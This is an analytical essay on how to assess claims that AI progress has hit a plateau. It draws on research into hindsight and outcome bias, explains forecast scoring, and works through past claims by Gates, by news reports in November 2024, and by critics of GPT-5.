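Two older decisions have close parallels in AI. The US economy shrank in early 1980, recovered for a year and shrank again from July 1981. The committee called this two recessions, partly because the main indicators had recovered enough in between. Someone who sees one modest new record between two flat stretches must similarly judge whether it ended the plateau. In 1990, employment peaked in June but industrial production peaked in September, according to *The Business Cycle Dating Process*, which calls the official date of July a reasonable compromise. A claim made that August that the economy had peaked would have been true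 by employment but false by industrial production.

NBER has no fixed formula for weighing its measures, which works for a standing committee with no stake in the answer. A critic assessing an opponent's claim has more reason to choose the measure and the rule before looking at the result.

### What hindsight does to judgment

People who assess an old claim usually know what happened next, and this can distort their assessment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when we know exactly what the odds were.

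*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments on hindsight bias with students in Israel. The students read 150-word accounts of events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so at least three of the four were misinformed. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Each of the 24 outcomes presented as true seemed more likely to the students who had read that it occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

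That alone is not necessarily a mistake, because we can learn something from an outcome about how such events work. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who had not been told the outcome, which is very close to judging what a commentator could have known. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

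It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A reader who knows that AI kept improving may similarly pick out one promising result from early in a flat stretch and forget how many others led nowhere.

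People misremember their own forecasts too. Fischhoff describes a study in which participants estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An assessor should therefore rely on what a speaker published at the time, not on what the speaker recalls.

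FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12.

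Two reviews of the wider research found effects in between. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but modest on average, and it seems to depend a lot on the circumstances.

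The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

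Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which ruled out the explanation that the students suspected the physician knew something they did not. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the safe $200 lower when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

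Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The difference of 1.10 standard deviations is large, but it comes from a single scenario.

None of these experiments used claims about AI, so we don't know how strongly hindsight distorts judgments of such claims. An easy precaution is to decide whether the evidence of the time supported a claim, and write down the reasons, before looking up what happened afterwards. Assessors who already know the outcome can't forget it, but if they write down their reasons, other people can check whether those reasons rely on later information.

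### Private evidence, vague words and repetition

Sometimes it is fair to count an outcome in a speaker's favour. Baron and Hershey point out that if a decision-maker may have known things we don't, a good outcome is evidence that they did. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee of an AI company who predicts a slowdown has seen internal data. Suppose also that such a prediction comes true 90% of the time if the employee has seen the data and 50% of the time otherwise. After one correct prediction, the chance that the employee had seen the data is

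0.3 · 0.9 / (0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.5) = 44%

The prediction gains some credibility, but one success doesn't prove inside knowledge. It is best to judge such a claim first on the public evidence, which is all readers had apart from the speaker's word, and again if the private evidence comes out.

When a claim is vague, an assessor should list its reasonable readings. "AI has hit a wall" could mean that scores have stopped rising or that larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains. The surrounding text often shows which one the speaker meant. If it doesn't, the assessor can judge each reading separately. If every reading gets the same verdict, that verdict applies to the claim. Otherwise, the claim as worded cannot be decided. Choosing a reading after seeing which one came true would make it possible to call almost any speaker right or wrong.

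Hedged claims are easier to support and earn less credit. "Progress may be slowing" is compatible with nearly anything that happens next, so the speaker deserves little praise or blame for the outcome. The claim should be judged by whether the evidence justified that degree of doubt. "Probably" means a chance above one half, so it needs much better evidence than "may".

Someone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right if one ever happens. If the chance of a plateau starting is 15% each year, a commentator who predicts one every January has a 62% chance of being right at least once in six years. Each prediction should count separately, so a commentator who is right only in the sixth year has been right once in six predictions. The same rule should apply to a commentator who predicts every January that progress will continue, who would be right in 85% of years on average without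 knowing anything about AI.

### Scoring forecasts

A single probability forecast can't be graded by itself unless the probability was 0% or 100%. If someone gives a plateau a 70% chance, we should expect no plateau three times in ten. Fischhoff makes the same point about nuclear war, whose absence in the 1960s refutes only people who were certain it would happen then.

Many forecasts together can be graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

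Brier score = average of (q − o)²

Here q is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score for a single forecast is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. The table shows five invented forecasters who each made ten forecasts about whether a plateau would occur. A plateau occurred in two of the ten cases.

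| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gave 60% in the two cases with a plateau and 10% in the others | 0.04 |
| Always gave 20% | 0.16 |
| Always gave 0% | 0.20 |
| Always gave 50% | 0.25 |
| Always gave 90% | 0.65 |

The forecaster who always ruled out a plateau was right eight times out of ten but did worse than the one who always gave a plateau a 20% chance.

Ten forecasts are too few for a reliable ranking, however. If the true chance of a plateau is 20% each time, there is an 11% chance that none occurs in ten cases, and the forecaster who always gave 0% would then get a perfect score. The forecasts also have to concern separate events. Ten monthly forecasts about whether AI will plateau in the same year all depend on one outcome, so they provide little more information about the forecaster than one would. Most commentators give no probability, and an assessor who supplies one afterwards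 can produce almost any score.

### A procedure

1. Restate the claim with a measure, a definition of the frontier and a window of time. If the wording allows several versions, keep them all.
2. Fix the date on which the speaker made the claim. If the speaker later repeated it, treat that as a new claim.
3. Gather only what was public by that date, using the scores as they stood then.
4. Name the rival hypothesis, usually that the earlier trend was continuing, and work out how different the results should be under each. Then decide whether the evidence supported the claim, and write down why.
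5. Add the later evidence, including corrections, late test results and newer models.
6. Say whether the claim was true, supported and borne out. Any of the three answers may be "cannot be decided".

Naming a rival hypothesis is the step that people most often skip. Take the index that had been rising 15 points a year. If the record then rises by x points in some period, the evidence favours a plateau over continued growth by a factor of

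e^( [ (x − g)² − (x − r)² ] / 2σ² )

where g is the rise we would expect from continued growth, r is the rise at a quarter of the old pace, and σ is the standard error of the measured rise. If each score has an error of 1.5 points, σ is about 2.1.

| Observed rise | Expected if growth continued | Expected at a quarter of the pace | Evidence for a plateau over growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points in 2 months | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2 to 1 |
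| 1 point in 6 months | 7.5 | 1.9 | 100 to 1 |
| 7 points in 6 months | 7.5 | 1.9 | 1 to 18 |

How much this evidence should change our minds depends on how likely a plateau seemed beforehand. Two flat months would raise a chance of one in ten to 18%, and a chance of one in two to 66%. Reasonable people could therefore disagree, and we cannot decide whether the evidence supported a plateau. After six months with a rise of one point, the same starting chances become 92% and 99%, so the evidence supports the claim from either starting point. These figures are too high for real data, because they ignore gaps between releases and the chance that one model is unusually weak, but they show how much four more months can matter.

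Suppose someone announces a plateau because of the six-month case, and testers later find a fault in the grading program. The corrected record shows a rise of seven points in those months and another 15 in the following year. The evidence available at the time supported the claim, but the claim was false, and the following year's results did not bear it out.

### People who said there was no slowdown

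"There is no slowdown" is also a claim about a particular measure and period, and it should be tested against a rival hypothesis. A rise of seven points in six months, almost exactly on trend, is strong evidence against a plateau. But at half the old pace we would expect a rise of 3.75 points, and the seven-point rise favours growth at the old pace over that milder slowdown by only 3 to 1. Citing it to show that progress had not slowed at all would have claimed more than the data could support.

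"There is no evidence of a slowdown" is a weaker claim than "there is no slowdown", and can be true because nobody has looked or because the tests are too noisy. After two flat months, someone who thinks trends usually continue may reasonably still expect growth, but that expectation comes from their starting assumption and not from the two months of data, which point slightly the other way. Anyone who criticises a plateau claim for relying on two months of scores should not accept a denial that relies on the same two months.

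Corrections have to apply to both sides. A critic who repairs a faulty grading program because it hid progress should also check for leaked test questions, which can create the appearance of progress. Likewise, a denial that AI has plateaued can be true and well supported when it is made, even if progress stops the following month. The speaker should get the same credit for good reasoning as someone who announced a plateau on sound evidence just before a breakthrough.

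## How do three well-known plateau claims come out?

The claim that by late 2024 larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped is the narrowest of the three, and the only one that holds up well. In October 2023 Bill Gates described progress up to then correctly, but his forecast was wrong. In August 2025 critics were right that GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's promises, but wrong to infer that AI as a whole was hitting a wall. In the verdicts below, a plateau is a rise of less than a quarter of the earlier pace, and a claim is borne out if the plateau lasted another year.

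### October 2023: Gates on GPT-4

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made his claim in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. BizPac Review (2023), a partisan American site, gives the fullest English wording: "We have reached a plateau." In its translation, Gates is talking about OpenAI's GPT model and does not expect the next version to be much better than GPT-4. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* describes the claim similarly, so its scope is fairly clear even in translation. The two accounts differ on whether Gates called the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 "incredible". The Decoder says he did, which is more plausible because he used that improvement as his example of a major one.

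Gates expected developers to make AI cheaper and more reliable within two to five years, enough for uses such as drug development and health advice, so he was not predicting a general halt. He also said he could be wrong, and that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, expected GPT-5 to be significantly better.

Gates's claim fits the record at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody had released a better model by October. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that no model since has led for as long. Gates had waited even longer, because OpenAI's leaders had shown him their new technology at his house in 2022.

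But seven flat months were weak evidence that progress had stopped. OpenAI had taken 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the next big step took as long, the record could easily have been flat in October 2023 even if progress had continued. Other companies' failure to beat GPT-4 was slightly better evidence, but they had started from behind.

A model can lead for a full year without progress slowing. Before April 2024, the ECI was rising about 8 points a year. If GPT-4 was 8 points above the trend at its release, the trend would have taken a year to reach its score. We can't check how far above the trend it was, because Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

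The plateau ended soon after Gates described it. The record rose faster in the year after his interview than it had before, reaching 136.6 by September 2024, 11 points above GPT-4. GPT-5 later scored 24 points more than GPT-4. It could also take in 400,000 tokens at once, compared with GPT-4's 33,000, and cost less than a tenth as much per token, as Obsolete points out.

Obsolete also says that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%, but this comparison unfairly favours GPT-5. The 2.8% comes from a test without an agent harness, and the same version of GPT-4 solved about 22% with one. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from the harness, though the remaining improvement is still large.

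We can also compare GPT-5 with Gates's own standard, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR's original estimates of the time horizon doubled about seven times in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They doubled nearly five times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is slightly faster. The second improvement was smaller in total only because the period was shorter.

Gates soon changed his emphasis. In mid-2024 an interviewer asked him whether the clustering of leading models around GPT-4's scores meant that AI was plateauing. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, he expected "two more turns of the crank on scaling", using video and synthetic data. He thought the bigger opportunity was "metacognition", in which a model plans its approach to a problem and checks its answer, and he expected some progress on it within a year. OpenAI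 released its first reasoning models a few months later, so this forecast was much more accurate than the one he had given Handelsblatt.

By 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5's release, Gates was saying that the speed of AI surprised even him (Coacci, 2025, *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’*). A week or so later, Windows Central's *Bill Gates’ 2-Year Prediction* suggested that GPT-5's poor reception might have proved his 2023 claim right. A year after that, he said that recent improvements had far surpassed his expectations and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was in a meaningful sense better at coding than he was (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*). This seems to be the closest he has come to withdrawing the claim.

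Gates's claim was true of the best released models, but the public evidence supported it only as a guess, and it did not hold over the following year. The verdict would change most if Gates had meant only pre-training. TheZvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, in which case the claim would have held for about two years. But Gates compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 as products, and in 2024 he still expected gains from scaling, so limiting his claim to pre-training is probably too generous.

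### November 2024: larger models, smaller gains

Within a few days in November 2024, three news organisations reported that the leading developers were having trouble improving their models. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was not reliably better at coding than its predecessor. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from expensive new models. Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

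Altman and the reporters could all be right. The reporters mainly claimed that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains. Reuters also reported that developers were instead training models to reason and giving them more computing power while they answered. Many readers took the reports to mean that AI itself had stopped improving, and Altman was replying to that broader claim.

The claim about pre-training was credible at the time because similar accounts came from several companies and Sutskever had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. But most sources were anonymous and gave no loss curves or test scores. Technical faults or bad data can also delay a model or make it disappointing, and such a case would be weak evidence about scaling in general.

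OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so outsiders could test it. The table shows results OpenAI published at launch. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main non-reasoning model, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
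| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

The larger run did bring gains. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and was especially good at recalling facts. But the small reasoning model did much better at mathematics and programming, and GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. Reasoning was the better investment for a company deciding where to spend its next billion dollars.

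OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the company had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It also estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. This complicates the claim about pre-training, because part of the apparent plateau came about because developers chose to stop making their pre-training runs larger.

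The choice was still a response to low returns, at least compared with the alternative. It lasted a little over a year. According to OpenAI's figures, pre-training began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. The plateau Sutskever described was therefore real for practical purposes, but not permanent.

Evidence that was already public contradicted the broader claim. OpenAI had released o1-preview, which made large gains in mathematics and science, two months before the reports. In December, five weeks after Altman's reply, it announced o3. According to Obsolete, o3 raised the record by double-digit percentages on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests. The record on the ECI rose from 136.6 to 154.0 between the reports and November 2025.

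Even models without reasoning kept improving. Epoch AI estimates that they have gained 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with 8 points a year for the whole frontier before April 2024. That is a slowdown, but nowhere near a plateau by the definition used here. Better post-training may account for some of the gain, so the figure doesn't measure the contribution of larger pre-training runs.

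"There is no wall" was therefore true of AI's abilities. The results from o1-preview already supported it, and those from o3 and later models confirmed it. Altman probably had stronger evidence than the public, since OpenAI announced o3 so soon afterwards. But he also had a financial interest in denying a slowdown, and his reply did not address the reports about Orion.

The claim about pre-training was probably true, had moderate support in November 2024 and held for the following year. The most useful missing fact is what OpenAI predicted for Orion before training it, which would show whether the reports described more than the ordinary diminishing returns of a scaling law. The claim that AI had stopped improving was not true, was not supported in November 2024 and did not hold for the following year. Those verdicts could change only if o1 and o3 turned out to have improved almost entirely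 on tests resembling their training.

### August 2025: what critics said about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Within days, newspapers and researchers cited it as evidence of a slowdown, though they didn't all make the same claim.

Two days after the release, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2025) granted in *GPT-5* that the model "may be a moderate quantitative improvement" but argued that it still failed in the same ways as its predecessors, including at chess, reasoning and vision. He defined hitting a wall as making real progress in some respects while remaining stuck in others, so a new benchmark record doesn't refute his claim.

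Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher, was more cautious in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article that first appeared in The Conversation on 11 August. He identified the main innovation as a router, which sends each question to a suitable model and sets how much effort to spend on it. He thought that by relying on a router, developers might be admitting that they could not improve language models much further towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

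The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) made the widest case. It reported that developers had used up the free training data on the internet and were short of computing power. It also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compared the situation to the start of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when investors abandoned the field. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, made the narrower claim that returns were diminishing for language models trained only on text. He saw no ceiling for systems trained on video and other data.

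Others had expected a slowdown before GPT-5 appeared. The columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) had told investors in January to prepare for a year without much tangible progress, and called GPT-5 a tiny step towards AGI. Fitch (2025), in *AI's Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing*, wrote that models increasingly seemed to be plateauing, and mentioned a delayed rollout at Meta.

### Faults at the launch

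Much of the disappointment came from problems with the product. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and restored some after 3,000 people signed a petition. According to Windows Central, Altman said the router had been broken at first, which made GPT-5 seem less intelligent.

Even when the router worked, GPT-5 was hard to judge because the name covered models of very different ability. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 came top of Artificial Analysis's ranking at high effort but ranked below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. People who did not pay or did not know which setting to choose sometimes got one of the weaker models. Their complaints about the product were fair, but they were poor evidence of the best that AI could do.

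Marcus also cited a betting market in which the implied chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Bettors were predicting which company would lead, and OpenAI could lose that race because a competitor was improving faster.

### The scores available that month

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was some of the critics' best evidence. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that the model has to work out and apply, so memorised knowledge helps little. ARC Prize reported 9.9% for GPT-5 and about 16% for Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, Rovatsos gave scores of 42% for GPT-5 and 44% for Grok 4.

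GPT-5 did not set a record on either test, but these scores don't show that AI had stopped improving, because Grok 4 was only a month old. GPT-5 also did better on ARC-AGI-2 than OpenAI's previous leading model, o3, which had scored no more than 6.5%. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is about seven of the test's 120 puzzles, which chance could easily explain.

A Princeton team that included Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-5 on science, web, coding and customer-service tasks. Heikkilä and colleagues report that it consistently ranked in the middle but was cheaper and much faster than other models. Getting similar results for less money is also progress, but it doesn't raise the best performance available.

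Marcus relied most on a new study from Arizona State University, which found that reasoning in language models breaks down on problems unlike their training data. He said the study showed this weakness even in the latest models. But its main experiments used very small models trained from scratch, so it was only indirect evidence about GPT-5.

On the other side, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a new record. Its original estimate for o3 was about 94 minutes. The releases were 113 days apart, so the horizon was doubling about every 208 days:

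113 / log₂(137 / 94) ≈ 208

That is almost exactly METR's long-run trend of seven months. METR's January 2026 edition raised the two estimates to 121 and 214 minutes, which shortens the doubling time to about 137 days:

113 / log₂(214 / 121) ≈ 137

Neither figure is precise. GPT-5's 95% interval in the later edition runs from 117 to 480 minutes. If we keep o3 at 121 minutes, the lower end implies no progress and the upper end implies a doubling every 57 days. This one pair of models neither rules out a slowdown nor gives a reason to believe in one.

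### Compared with what?

People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 saw an enormous improvement, while people who compared it with o3 saw a small one. The difference comes mainly from the length of the interval, since the pace was nearly the same in both cases:

| Comparison | Time between releases | Growth in 50% horizon | Doubling time | Rise in ECI | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 days | 61-fold | 148 days | 24 | 10 |
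| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 days | 1.8-fold | 137 days | 3 | 9.5 |

Obsolete argues that critics made this mistake when comparing generations. They compared GPT-5 with competitors that were a few months old, but remembered how GPT-4 compared with much older technology. ChatGPT had launched with a model nearly a year behind the best that developers could build, which made the step up to GPT-4 feel larger. Obsolete also notes that the name GPT-5 would probably have seemed better deserved if OpenAI had given it to the model it announced in December 2024.

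More frequent releases make each improvement harder to notice. Since February 2024 the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. At 15 points a year, that is roughly two points per change, which is within the measurement error for a single model. When an industry improves in many small steps, many launches will therefore be disappointing even if progress is fast.

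Some comparisons with GPT-4 were also misleading because GPT-4's scores had left less room for improvement. A New Scientist article said that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's had been on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked for examples, the article's author named MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93%. GPT-5 could not have repeated GPT-4's gain of 67 points, because only 33 were left, but it eliminated about four fifths of GPT-4's remaining errors.

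There may still have been a mild slowdown. The ECI had been rising about 15 points a year since April 2024, and from o3 to GPT-5 it rose at about two thirds of that pace. But that comparison depends on a three-point difference between two uncertain scores, so it isn't reliable. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, the pace was 14.8 points a year. Epoch had not yet published the index in August 2025, so the critics could not have used it.

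### Was GPT-5 a test of scaling?

Marcus told Heikkilä and colleagues that GPT-5 had been the symbol of the whole effort to reach AGI by scaling, and that it had failed. Their article also described GPT-5 as made with many more chips than GPT-4. But if Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which would make it a poor test of whether more computing power still helps. It is still fair to judge GPT-5 against OpenAI's publicity, which had encouraged people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

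At a dinner with reporters that month, Altman was more modest than in his launch speech. He said that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate" but that chatbots were "not going to get much better." This is reasonable, because most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, and a stronger model can't improve much on an answer that is already good. It also fits what Marcus told The New Yorker, as reported in Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, that he did not hear many companies saying the models of 2025 were much more useful than those of 2024.

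According to Obsolete, the first version of the Financial Times article cut short a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, so that he seemed to support the idea of a slowdown. The newspaper later restored his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

### The next twelve months

Results from the following year count against the claim that AI was slowing down. METR's longest time horizon rose from under four hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview the next spring. The ECI record rose 17 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5's release. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 6% in July 2025 to 88% in June 2026, partly because Epoch corrected faulty problems. The columnist's forecast of a year without tangible progress was also wrong, since the ECI record rose 11 points between o1 in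 December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Models also improved on ARC-AGI-2, the test Marcus had cited. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% that November, and GPT-5.2 scored more than 50% in December, five times GPT-5's result. This counts against the view that models had stopped improving on unfamiliar problems, though developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. The later models still made factual errors, so Marcus was right that some kinds of failure would persist. Because he did not name a measure or a threshold, his claim leaves open whether they persisted at the same rate.

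Rovatsos's inference from the router holds up less well. A company may add a router just to save money on easy questions, and the models that set records over the following year were still built on large language models. Russell's comparison with the 1980s was a warning about what investors might do if they lost confidence. Investors still had confidence a year later, when The Philadelphia Inquirer described an industry spending trillions of dollars on data centres.

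The claim that GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's promises was true and well supported, but the claim that AI was hitting a wall was false. The evidence available in August 2025, taken together, did not support it, and neither did evidence from the following year. Results from a large set of ordinary workplace tasks that o3, GPT-5 and the models of 2026 all attempted under the same conditions could do the most to change this verdict. If the newer models did hardly better on those tasks, critics would have noticed a slowdown in daily use that the benchmarks did not show.

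| Claim | True at the time? | Supported by the evidence then? | Borne out over the next year? | What would most change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023: GPT technology has reached a plateau (Gates) | Yes, for released models | No, except as a guess | No | Proof that he meant pre-training alone |
| November 2024: larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains than hoped | Probably | Yes, moderately | Yes | OpenAI's forecast for Orion, next to its actual results |
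| November 2024: AI has stopped improving | No | No | No | Proof that o1's and o3's gains were confined to tests resembling their training |
| November 2024: "there is no wall" (Altman, about AI's abilities) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same proof about o1 and o3 |
| August 2025: GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's promises | Yes | Yes | Not a forecast | A definition of "PhD-level" from before the launch that GPT-5 met |
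| August 2025: AI is hitting a wall | No, though a mild slowdown is possible | No | No | Flat results on ordinary work from o3 to the models of 2026 |
| August 2025: models remain stuck on the same kinds of failure (Marcus) | Partly | Partly | Cannot be decided | Error rates on a fixed set of unfamiliar problems |
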